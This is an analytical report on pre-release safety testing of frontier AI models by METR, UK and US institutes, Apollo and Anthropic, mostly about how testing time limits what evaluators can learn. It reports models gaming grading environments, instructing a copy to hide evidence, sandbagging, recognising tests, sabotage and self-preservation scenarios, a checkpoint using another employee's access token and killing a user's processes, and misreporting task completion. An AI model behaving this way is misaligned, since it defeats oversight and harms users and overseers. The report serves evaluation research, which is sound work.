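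All results in the published report date from after the bug notice, except those METR labels as coming from an early checkpoint. METR therefore had only about two days of valid results when it sent its draft, and less than a week of them when its two weeks ran out. Counting from first access would give a testing window several times longer.

The earlier days were still useful because METR had read many failed runs by an early checkpoint and found seven tasks with faults, such as ambiguous instructions or a need for tools that its agent lacked. It could use that knowledge when testing the final version.

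METR estimated a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, against 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. The 95% confidence interval ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then checked whether it might have badly underestimated the model:

- Removing the seven faulty tasks raised the estimate to 3 hours 28 minutes, and raised GPT-5's by about the same proportion.
- A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and staff confirmed 14. Counting those as successes gave an estimate of about 3 hours 48 minutes.
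- OpenAI's own Codex scaffold seemed to do much worse than METR's, but METR could not run it on exactly the same tasks and did not complete a fully fair comparison.
- On each of two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, the model failed all five attempts, counting those by an early checkpoint.

None of these checks changed METR's view that the model was a small improvement on GPT-5. They also suggest what an evaluator can do in a short time with methods that already work. METR partly had to invent a way to test o1-preview, but here it was checking whether the model departed from a pattern it had already measured.

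METR's check for sandbagging was more limited. It examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, from two checkpoints, and found no sign that the model had considered underperforming. The monitor it used on some of them had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging, so it could miss real ones. METR warned against drawing confident conclusions from such a small sample and hoped to read the reasoning from all its main tests in future. More time could help with that if OpenAI gave METR access to the reasoning throughout.

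METR also tried to make one assessment cover later models. It projected OpenAI's progress over the next six months and allowed for the possibility that the company already had equally capable models in internal use 60 days before release. At the high end of its projections, the time horizon reached 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR adopted 20 hours as a conservative upper limit, and confidential information from OpenAI supported that choice. METR judged that models below this limit would probably be too unreliable to speed up AI research tenfold or to replicate on their own.

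This approach addresses the problem METR had raised with GPT-5, because an assessment of the current model can provide some warning about the next one before anyone uses it internally. But it depends on the trend continuing, and METR said it could not rule out a break caused by a new algorithm or an especially large increase in computing power. METR also assumed that OpenAI's assurances were true without independently verifying them. A longer test of the finished model would not have let METR verify most of them, since they concern how OpenAI trained the model and uses it internally.

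### GPT-5.6 Sol: three estimates from the same test

By June 2026, OpenAI was giving METR much of the access and information that METR had lacked in 2024. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version (presumably one with fewer restrictions on its answers), access to the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex software, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR still did not get a reliable estimate of the model's time horizon.

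The obstacle was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated with the same kind of agent setup. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted concealed source code that described the expected answer.

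METR's estimate depended on what it did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | METR gives none |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The same change in scoring had raised the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by a factor of only about 1.4. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time human work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

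The time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. Results on long tasks largely determine that length, so it is very sensitive to how METR scores cheating on them. Counting cheating as failure may deny the model credit for tasks it could have solved honestly. If METR instead counts cheating as success, the model gets credit for finding a bug rather than doing the work, and the time horizon lands far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

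More days of testing alone would not have shown which scoring rule gives the right answer. Repeating the tests would reduce the error from having few attempts, but if the model kept cheating on the same long tasks, the new attempts would have the same problem.

METR thinks that its scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can affect how often a model cheats. With longer access, staff could have tried clearer instructions, which might have produced more honest attempts. They could also have fixed the bugs the model exploited and rerun those tasks. But changing the tasks or prompts for one model makes its score harder to compare with those of earlier models, unless METR retests those models too.

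The more lasting remedy is a set of tasks with more long ones and fewer loopholes. METR had said in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that it had very few tasks of 20 hours or more and was working on others. It can do much of this work before a developer gives it a new model, but it may discover some loopholes only when a strong enough model exploits them.

METR still said it did not believe that GPT-5.6 Sol would allow full automation of AI research, or that the model met OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this view on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond the best existing ones. The conclusion may well be right, but METR relied less on its own measurement than it had for GPT-5, even though it had broader access this time.

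METR focused on what the model could do and did not try to fully assess its alignment. OpenAI told METR about incidents of bad behaviour by the model, including attempts to instruct another copy to conceal evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that this behaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. It would worry more if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, because training might have taught that model to avoid detection. METR said a traditional pre-release test could not resolve this worry, since evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI has since made METR one of its four embedded assessors, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

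METR does not give a testing window for GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers can't tell from its report whether the measurement problem arose in a few days or over several weeks. Later in the year, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and described those models' capabilities as also "getting harder to measure". Evaluators don't face a launch deadline when they test a model that is already public, so short windows before release cannot be the whole explanation.

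### OpenAI's right to review METR's reports

METR received confidential information for its tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve what METR published. METR says the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material and intellectual property. METR did not change its conclusions, main points or tone as a result of the review.

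OpenAI nevertheless had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on information it had not made public. METR therefore asks readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on. METR could freely publish anything based only on information that had since become public, such as results anyone could reproduce with the released model.

The information that let METR say more about recent models also gave OpenAI more legal control over what METR could publish. Extra weeks of ordinary access would not bring the same restriction once the model was public, but METR wouldn't learn from them how OpenAI had trained the model or what had gone wrong inside the company. METR accepted the terms as a reasonable way to try out this kind of evaluation, and its account of the review gives no sign that OpenAI abused its position. Readers would have more reason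 for confidence if the agreement prevented OpenAI from blocking a conclusion about safety.

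## Government institutes' tests of o1 and later models

The American and British institutes have government backing and can borrow experts from security agencies, so they might seem better placed than a nonprofit such as METR to get time with an unreleased model. Both have published detailed accounts of their tests of particular models, but they rarely disclose how long they had access.

### The joint test of o1

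US AISI (now CAISI) and UK AISI tested o1 before OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024. In their technical report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the length of their access only as "a limited period". Each institute ran its own tests, and the two worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. They shared initial findings with OpenAI before the release and published their results on 18 December.

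The institutes gave more detail about the order of the work. Staff ran draft tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They adjusted prompts and environments, then ran the full set of tests. Some faults remained, so they made more repairs using the practice tasks and ran the full set again before preparing their report. They had to do all of this within the access period.

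The version the institutes tested had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so their staff changed the prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors. METR had encountered the same problems with o1, so at least three outside teams spent part of their limited access making much the same fixes.

| Test | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US, 40 public hacking challenges | 45% | 35% |
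| UK, hacking challenges for technical non-experts | 79% | 90% |
| UK, hacking challenges for apprentices | 36% | 46% |
| US, improving machine-learning models | 48% | 49% |
| UK, software engineering | 50% | 67% |
| UK, general reasoning | 57% | 58% |

In the hacking tests, a model got credit for a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience. The technical report gives o1's apprentice score as 46% in one summary line but 36% in its detailed results. The machine-learning score runs from 0% for no improvement to 100% for the best improvement people had made.

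Only US AISI published results in biology, the third area. On multiple-choice questions about practical research, o1 did worse than human experts in four of five categories and about as well in the fifth, which involved reading tables from scientific papers. Giving the model software for handling DNA sequences raised its scores. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, a summary from US AISI's parent agency, describes o1 as largely on par with the comparison models, apart from some extra ability in cryptography.

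That extra ability consisted of three challenges that no other model solved. o1 solved one of them in all ten attempts, another in three and the last only once. The single success shows why repeated runs matter. If a model succeeds on a challenge with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts all fail is

(1 − p)^n

If a model has a 10% chance of showing an ability on each attempt, ten attempts will miss it 35% of the time and five will miss it 59% of the time. A tester who halves the number of attempts to save time will miss more of the abilities that a model shows only occasionally. But attempts can run in parallel, so a bigger budget or a faster connection may help as much as extra days.

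### Which of the caveats concern time

US AISI and UK AISI attached many caveats to these results, only some of which concern the length of access. The clearest of those came from UK AISI, which said that it could not assess the ceiling of o1's capabilities "given the time constraints and limitations of this testing exercise", and that more elicitation and manual probing would have told it more. It had tried a single agent design on the hacking tasks and had not tailored it to o1 on individual tasks. Both institutes expected users, who would have much longer with the model, to find ways to get better performance from it.

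Other gaps came from cost or from limits the testers set themselves. o1 matched human experts on 33 questions about DNA cloning when US AISI sampled 20 answers to each question and took the most frequent one. US AISI did not repeat this on the 600 DNA and protein sequence questions because it would have cost too much. On the hacking challenges, it stopped each attempt after 100 messages, although o1 was still solving new challenges when the other models had more or less levelled off.

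The remaining caveats concern the tests themselves, so more weeks of running them would not have helped. Most of UK AISI's hacking tasks were at non-expert or apprentice level, only two were at expert level, and none resembled the work of a state-backed group. UK AISI also ran no automated tests of social engineering. Many tasks needed several skills at once, so a model weak in one could fail without showing its strength in another. US AISI rewrote some of its multiple-choice biology questions so that models had to produce the answer themselves, and scores generally fell, which suggests that the original format overstated the models' ability. The institutes could fix most of these problems between evaluations, without access to unreleased models.

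The institutes tested a version of o1 that lacked the full set of safeguards planned for the public, and they warned that an updated version might give different results. They also describe it as a version of the o1 released on 5 December, so it is unclear how far the two differed. They called their findings preliminary and the assessment partial. NIST added, correctly, that more time and resources could have widened both the findings and the conclusions, but it did not separate time from resources. A developer decides how long access lasts, while a government decides how many people and computers to assign to the tests.

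The institutes had already done one joint test, of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* dates those results to 19 November, four weeks after the release. The o1 results came 13 days after o1's release. The institutes reused some of their earlier work: US AISI again gave the model biology software, and the institutes compared o1 with the upgraded Sonnet, among other models. Experience from the first test may have helped them publish the second sooner, but two cases can't establish that, and the time needed for official clearance could explain the difference just as well.

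### Preparing before the model arrives

Two days after Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet, the British institute set out how it tries to cope with tight schedules. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes a pilot system with tests of increasing depth:

- Light tests are automated and take a few days, or one to two weeks once staff have checked and reported the results.
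- Standard tests add elicitation tailored to the model, new attack strategies and some probing by experts, and take one to two weeks.
- Elevated tests involve extensive work by experts and sometimes trials that compare people with and without the model's help. They can take several weeks.

A surprising or worrying result at one level of testing triggers the next. This makes sense for a team that can't test everything, but it fits badly with a fixed launch date. A model that triggers every level would need roughly a month or more of testing, and nobody knows that it will until the first tests are done. If the developer has allowed two weeks, the testers run out of time on the models that most need deeper tests. UK AISI also acknowledged that it did not know how often light tests miss dangers that deeper ones would catch.

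UK AISI deals with time pressure mainly by doing as much as possible before it connects the new model. It designs its tests, writes down the methods and scoring rules, measures how people or existing models perform, and drafts the form of the report. Senior staff and outside advisers also review the plan at this stage. The institute compares this to preregistration in science, where researchers commit to a method before they see the data. OpenAI's staff did something similar when they rehearsed for GPT-4o.

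A new team given two weeks with a model would have to write tasks, get its software working and measure how well people do on the tasks before any score meant much. That would probably leave little time to test the model itself. A team like UK AISI's can start running tests as soon as it has access and spend the remaining days investigating failures and odd results. It already knows how earlier models did, so it can tell at once whether a score is unusual.

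UK AISI leaves the final prompts, tool setup and settings out of its advance plans because staff have to work those out on the actual model. This process, called elicitation, is why the institutes had to run their o1 tests twice. Staff tune these on one group of tasks and score the model on another, so that the tuning doesn't inflate the result.

UK AISI also asked developers for access and information that would help it test more in a short window. It wanted a version of the model without refusal training, the ability to switch safeguards off, and permission to fine-tune. It asked for regular technical discussions with the company's own testers, before and during the test, along with their results and elicitation techniques. It asked only for enough time to test rigorously, check the results and report back before release, without specifying a number of days. It was considering doing most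 of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and resemble the model the developer will release. As with early checkpoints, nobody could specify precisely how close the resemblance must be.

### What early access to Claude Opus 4.5 made possible

UK AISI had only a short time to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. For Claude Opus 4.5, later that year, it had access to both an earlier checkpoint and a pre-release snapshot. In the resulting study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) looked for signs that a model would sabotage AI safety research if a company used it as a research assistant. They tested the snapshot alongside Sonnet 4.5, the older Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5.

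In each scenario, the model had to help change, improve or monitor an AI model, sometimes itself, and had opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. Using the open-source program Petri, another model played the user and made up any tool results. Staff drew on their conversations with the earlier checkpoint and Sonnet 4.5 to choose research goals likely to provoke unusual behaviour. These goals included making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report its users to the authorities.

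The institute's staff also had to make the scenarios believable, because Petri's standard transcripts often contained suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. They built an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, after studying the requests it sends to the company's servers. To check the imitation, they showed models pairs of transcripts, one from real work at the institute and one from the imitation doing similar tasks, and asked which was the test. The Opus 4.5 snapshot did best, answering correctly 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

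The study found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a small number of cases, and human reviewers checked some of them and judged them all to be false alarms. The snapshot and Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help, usually because they objected to the purpose of the research. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to format some text describing the study's scenarios.

Souly and colleagues could see the chain of thought of the Anthropic models but not of GPT-5. The snapshot mentioned the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases when it answered without reasoning and 17.1% when it reasoned first, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but this is weak evidence that it suspected nothing, because its reasoning was hidden.

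The testers could not rule out that a model would sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught, or in response to some trigger they hadn't tried. More time might help a little with that, and it would certainly allow a wider range of scenarios. It helps less with the models' ability to pick out sabotage scenarios. The models could barely tell the imitation from real work on everyday tasks, but they still recognized the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were so high. A scenario about retraining an AI to have different values looks like a test however well the tools work, at least until companies routinely give models such jobs.

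The study does not report how long the institute had access to either version, but it hints that such access can be unreliable. For one comparison, staff used the released Opus 4.5 because of "availability issues" with the snapshot. They expected much the same results because the two had scored similarly on related measures.

### The British tests of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and UK AISI published hacking results less than two weeks later. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level challenges. No model had solved any at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. It could not complete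 "Cooling Tower", a simulation that involves industrial control systems.

The institute then received a newer checkpoint. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. Ten attempts are too few to show that it was really twice as reliable as the earlier checkpoint on "The Last Ones". The "Cooling Tower" result matters more, because the earlier checkpoint had failed that simulation. Extra weeks with the earlier checkpoint might have uncovered some of that ability, but a tester could also have spent them confirming a failure that the newer checkpoint didn't share.

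UK AISI says its first round of tests on Mythos Preview took place before deployment, but neither account gives the date access began or the number of days the tests took. AISI stresses that the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show whether the model could break into a well-protected system. It also stresses that performance was still rising when the model reached the cap on the amount of text it could process in each attempt.

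The same May post has results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which solved "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts. UK AISI had first published its test of that model around the start of May, and the later post does not date its access or specify whether it tested GPT-5.5 before release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5*, the model's system card, mentions feedback on real uses from nearly 200 early-access partners before release. This suggests that early access itself was not especially scarce, although trying out a product for a business differs from looking for dangerous abilities.

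These two models also showed that ready-made tests become too easy as models improve. The institute's standard hacking suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well once staff lifted the cap on processing. Without that cap, success rates were so high that UK AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. A standing team can run such a suite in days, but that speed is of little use when models score close to 100%. The institute has been building harder simulations with active defences, largely outside any testing window.

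In July 2026, UK AISI reported cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, a problem METR had also encountered with GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI later disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. By 1 October it had tightened the security of its test environment and said that more remained to be done. It also released a tool that repeats a test until the estimate is steady, which should help teams with little time or computing power focus on tests whose results are still uncertain.

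UK AISI published its findings on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, more than three weeks after the model's launch and 25 days after the date of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. The institute's summary gives no dates for its access, so it is unclear whether the institute had the model before the public did.

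### CAISI's agreements

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the American institute's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for testing before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* dates the agreements to 5 May 2026 and notes that they also cover testing after release. Developers may supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, much as UK AISI had requested in 2024. CAISI already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

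CAISI has arrangements with five leading American developers. UK AISI has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft. Permission to test a model before release doesn't determine how early testing starts, so a developer could give evaluators two months or two days.

In July 2026, the two institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They found that it trailed the leading closed American models in hacking, and they again called the assessment preliminary. Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. Once such a model is released, testers no longer depend on the developer's timetable, but by then everyone else can download it too.

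### Whether governments get more time

The public record does not show that governments get more time than nonprofits. METR has disclosed testing windows of six days to about three weeks for several OpenAI models. The institutes tested o1 for a "limited period", and the lengths of their later tests are unknown. METR's window for o1 is not public either, so testing times cannot be compared even for this model, which all three organisations tested.

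Indirect evidence of how long the institutes had is mixed. They ran a full set of tests on o1 twice, in several fields, which suggests that they had more than a couple of days with it. UK AISI also saw an early checkpoint of Opus 4.5 and a later one of Mythos Preview. But METR has received early checkpoints too, and UK AISI wrote in 2024 that independent evaluators often work under time pressure, especially when a launch is close.

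Governments clearly have more help with testing. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of o1's hacking attempts, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security assisted with biology. UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024. A team that size could put in more person-weeks than a small nonprofit over the same two weeks, although it also has more kinds of risk to cover.

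The institutes could largely settle how long they test models by publishing the dates their access began and ended, as METR did for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Those dates would contain no information about how to build a weapon or break into a network. A developer might prefer to keep them private because they could reveal when a model was ready, but that concern mostly disappears once the model is on sale.

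## Outside and in-house testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic published more dates for the outside testing of these two models than developers usually do, and it described its own tests of them at length. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Apollo Research and UK AISI tested both for signs of misalignment, such as deceiving users, resisting replacement or sabotaging research.

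| Model | Outside evaluator | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | From 22 September, seven days before release | Preliminary findings |
| Sonnet 4.5 | Apollo | No date published | Preliminary findings |
| Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | Three working days, no dates published | Findings on sabotage of safety research |
| Opus 4.6 | Apollo | From 24 January, 12 days before release | No formal assessment |

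### Sonnet 4.5: a week of access

Charnock and colleagues give two figures for Sonnet 4.5, saying once that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week and elsewhere that outside evaluators had "only 1 week". They cite Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) both times, but it gives an access date only for UK AISI, Monday 22 September. Anthropic released the model the following Monday. Fortune (2025) reports that the card came out with the model, so UK AISI also had to write up its findings within those seven days, five of them working days. UK AISI therefore had access for one week and less than a week for testing.

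Anthropic doesn't say when Apollo got access. It says both organisations sent their summaries "on fairly short notice", which is consistent with a window of about a week but doesn't prove there was one.

UK AISI tested how an early checkpoint behaved when it discovered or was told that another model would replace it. The checkpoint acted to preserve itself 1.9 times less often than Claude Sonnet 4 and 3.3 times less often than Claude Opus 4.1. It commented on being tested in 16.6% of cases, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Opus 4.1. UK AISI called the work preliminary and had only begun to check the results by varying the scenarios. It warned that the rates were useful for comparing models but did not predict behaviour in ordinary use.

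Apollo found no strategic deception in its tests, while comparison models had rates of up to 12%. The checkpoint could scheme but did so only rarely, when Apollo strongly prompted it to pursue a goal that rewarded subversion. It also deliberately underperformed when a scenario contained hints that a high score would lead to the removal of the ability being tested. The checkpoint unambiguously referred to being tested 58% of the time, up from 22% for Opus 4.1. In at least some tests, it was more likely to be honest when its chain of thought showed that it suspected a test. Apollo therefore could not rule out that the low deception rates were partly due to the checkpoint recognizing that it was being tested.

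Anthropic's staff saw the same thing in-house when they used a model as an automated auditor, which played users and set up scenarios for Sonnet 4.5. In about 13% of the transcripts, Sonnet 4.5 refused or objected because something looked like a test. In the best-known example, it told a simulated user that it would prefer they both be honest about what was happening. Fortune attributes the account of that exchange to evaluators at Anthropic and two outside organisations, but the exchange came from Anthropic's own automated auditor.

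Anthropic said both outside summaries matched its own view of the model. It found no significant differences between the checkpoints it had shared and the released version on the dimensions studied. The problem of a changing model, which took up much of METR's time with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, seems to have mattered less here.

### Why evaluation awareness makes tests take longer

Evaluation awareness weakens a clean result, and a simple calculation shows by how much.

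Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in a fraction m of the scenarios it takes to be real, and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises a fraction a of them, the chance that n independent scenarios all come out clean is

(1 − m(1 − a))^n

Suppose a tester runs 100 scenarios on a hypothetical model that misbehaves in 5% of the tests it doesn't recognise (m = 5%). If the model never recognises a test, it has only a 0.6% chance of passing all 100, so a clean result is strong evidence against this kind of misalignment. That chance rises to 8% if the model recognises half the tests and to 61% if it recognises 90%. At 90%, the tester would need about 1,000 scenarios to get evidence as strong as 100 unrecognised ones would give. The number of scenarios needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a), where a is the share of tests the model recognises.

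Computers can run 1,000 scenarios in parallel, so this alone wouldn't take many extra days. The larger difficulty is that models recognise some kinds of scenario more often than others. A scenario that offers a model the chance to do something terrible is often contrived, and the model may recognise nearly all scenarios of that kind. As a approaches 1, repetition stops helping. Testers also don't know the value of a, because a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

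Testers then have to design more realistic scenarios, check whether the model still recognises them as tests, and run older models through them for comparison. People have to do much of this work and may have to repeat it for the next model.

Anthropic had a chance to do some of it for Sonnet 4.5 because its staff noticed early signs of the problem. They had a separate copy of Opus 4.1 check each message from the auditor and reject those with obviously unrealistic elements. The filter reduced evaluation awareness by about 25% and increased misaligned behaviour by about 5%. The small increase suggests that the model had not been behaving much better because of the most obvious giveaways. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the subtler clues that remained.

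Staff also suppressed the patterns inside Sonnet 4.5 that represented being in a test, but the worst rates of misalignment they saw were still below those of earlier models. With Opus 4.6, the same technique modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse. The technique requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often don't have, as Charnock and colleagues note. Without that access, an outside evaluator given more weeks would have to rely on better scenarios.

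### Apollo's twelve days with Opus 4.6

Apollo received an early checkpoint of Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Those dates were 12 and 10 days before release. Counting that Monday, Apollo had at most eight working days before launch day. It may have used fewer, since nobody has published the date it stopped testing.

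In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it thought it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop. It decided not to issue a formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

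Apollo had been less strict four months earlier with Sonnet 4.5. It had also seen high evaluation awareness in that model, but it published the deception rates with a warning. The warning was easy to overlook beside a figure of 0%, so withholding the numbers for Opus 4.6 was reasonable.

UK AISI published findings on Opus 4.6 after testing an early checkpoint for only three working days. It found no instances of the model sabotaging AI safety research. The model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60% for Claude Opus 4.5. UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final version.

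It could work so quickly partly because it had already built a set of research scenarios and an imitation of Anthropic's programming agent for its tests of Opus 4.5. But its clean result had much the same weakness as Apollo's:

| UK AISI's measure of evaluation awareness | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a test without prompting | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picks the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
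| Recognises a single interaction as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned tests much less often than its predecessors but was better at spotting them when asked. In its own analysis, Anthropic also found high rates of unspoken awareness of being tested and concluded that the model was "not consistently forthright" about it. A tester who relied only on the first row of the table would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

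The low rate of mentions also contrasts with what Apollo saw, possibly because the two organisations used different scenarios and UK AISI had worked hard to make its own look real. UK AISI reported a narrow finding with much the same caveats as in its Opus 4.5 study, while Apollo judged that its preliminary tests were not worth reporting even as a limited result.

### How much of the problem was time

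Apollo's assessment of Opus 4.6 is missing because the model's awareness of being tested made the existing tests inadequate, and Apollo didn't have time to replace them before launch. A short window doesn't always prevent an evaluator from reporting, since Apollo had reported on Sonnet 4.5 at short notice and UK AISI reported on Opus 4.6 in three working days. If Opus 4.6 had rarely suspected a test, eight working days would probably have been enough for Apollo to publish preliminary findings again.

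A few more days of testing would probably have changed little. Apollo described the missing work as developing new experiments, which suggests at least weeks, though it gave no estimate. It also couldn't be sure that the new experiments would fool the model. Apollo did not say in its statement whether it asked Anthropic for an extension or would have had the staff to use one.

Apollo could perhaps have done some of this work before January. Evaluation awareness had been a known problem since at least September, and anyone could test Sonnet 4.5. But such preparation goes out of date quickly. UK AISI's single-interaction test showed that scenarios that seemed realistic enough for Opus 4.5 were much less convincing to Opus 4.6.

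Doubts about evaluation awareness also continued after the launch. On 10 February, five days after release, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report*, which argued that the risk of the model contributing to a catastrophe through sabotage was very low but not negligible. METR (2026) reviewed a version it received the next day. It agreed with the overall conclusion but had the impression that other worrying behaviours might remain undetected, and it recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness. It repeated this recommendation after reviewing a version it received on 3 March. METR was reviewing Anthropic's case and had no launch deadline, so its continuing doubts suggest that several more weeks would not by themselves have settled the question.

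### What Anthropic tested, and on which version

Anthropic ran evaluations for catastrophic risks on several Opus 4.6 checkpoints with broad safety training, on several "helpful-only" versions without safeguards, and on the final release candidate. Staff sampled each checkpoint several times on tasks that required the model to act over many steps. They also tested for misalignment continuously during fine-tuning.

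The results in the system card are for the final version unless Anthropic states otherwise. The main exception is the tests of dangerous capabilities. Some checkpoints did better on biological and chemical weapons tests and others on hacking or autonomous work, so Anthropic combined the highest scores that any checkpoint achieved. Many of these scores may therefore come from a checkpoint other than the one the public uses.

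For capabilities, this is a cautious method that makes good use of early testing time. If an earlier checkpoint could do something dangerous, the released model may be able to do it too with the right prompting. The method doesn't work for alignment, because honesty in an earlier checkpoint doesn't guarantee honesty in the final version. Anthropic therefore ran its alignment tests on the final model as well as earlier ones. To check for deliberate underperformance, for example, staff drew 1,000 transcripts from a mix of two partly trained checkpoints, the final model, and a helpful-only version. They found no explicit cases but acknowledged that the check could easily miss subtle, unspoken ones.

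A growing number of Anthropic's own staff also used the model for ordinary work throughout the late stages of training, and they sent in hundreds of observations. In one case, someone asked a checkpoint to submit a code change on GitHub without having logged it in. The checkpoint searched for another employee's misplaced access token and used it, even though it had identified the owner. In another case, a checkpoint shut down all of a user's processes after concluding that one had broken. An automated monitor also reviewed about 10% of the model's actions in Anthropic's programming tool and found similar incidents, but nothing more alarming.

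Internal deployment partly addresses the problem of evaluation awareness because the in-house team can observe the model doing real work for employees, such as fixing code. Apollo could not have collected this evidence with ordinary access to the model, however many weeks it had.

A small group of customers also tried earlier versions of Opus 4.6 before release. During the week of 26 January, when Apollo received its second checkpoint, Anthropic was comparing Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in real conversations on its website and app. It looked for problems in the conversations that users had rated or its classifiers had flagged. Opus 4.6 was harder to talk out of its ethical limits than Opus 4.5, but it more often misrepresented how much of a task it had completed.

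Anthropic says its alignment assessment drew on "hundreds of hours of expert time". At 40 hours a week, 200 to 900 hours is about 5 to 22 person-weeks. Apollo's staffing is not public, but a team of four working full time for its eight working days would put in 6.4 person-weeks. The gap in expert effort could therefore be anywhere from negligible to fairly large, and it may not match the gap in calendar time.

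Automation let testers do more in those hours. Anthropic generated tens or hundreds of thousands of test transcripts, and its experts inspected hundreds or thousands of them by hand. In two open-ended audits, staff launched 20 auditing agents at once, had a model propose 20 new directions based on the agents' findings, and repeated the cycle about 50 times. Outside evaluators can also automate tests, but they usually lack the training transcripts that Anthropic also screened and its experience in eliciting the model's best work. On one AI research task, the model performed more than twice as well with an experimental in-house scaffold as with the company's standard one.

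Anthropic did less testing on Sonnet 4.5 because the model fell below the company's threshold for a comprehensive assessment, defined as at least four times the effective computing power or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Staff tested multiple checkpoints of this model as well, but they relied mainly on automated tests for catastrophic risks, so a long period of in-house testing does not always include months of expert study.

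### Time pressure inside Anthropic

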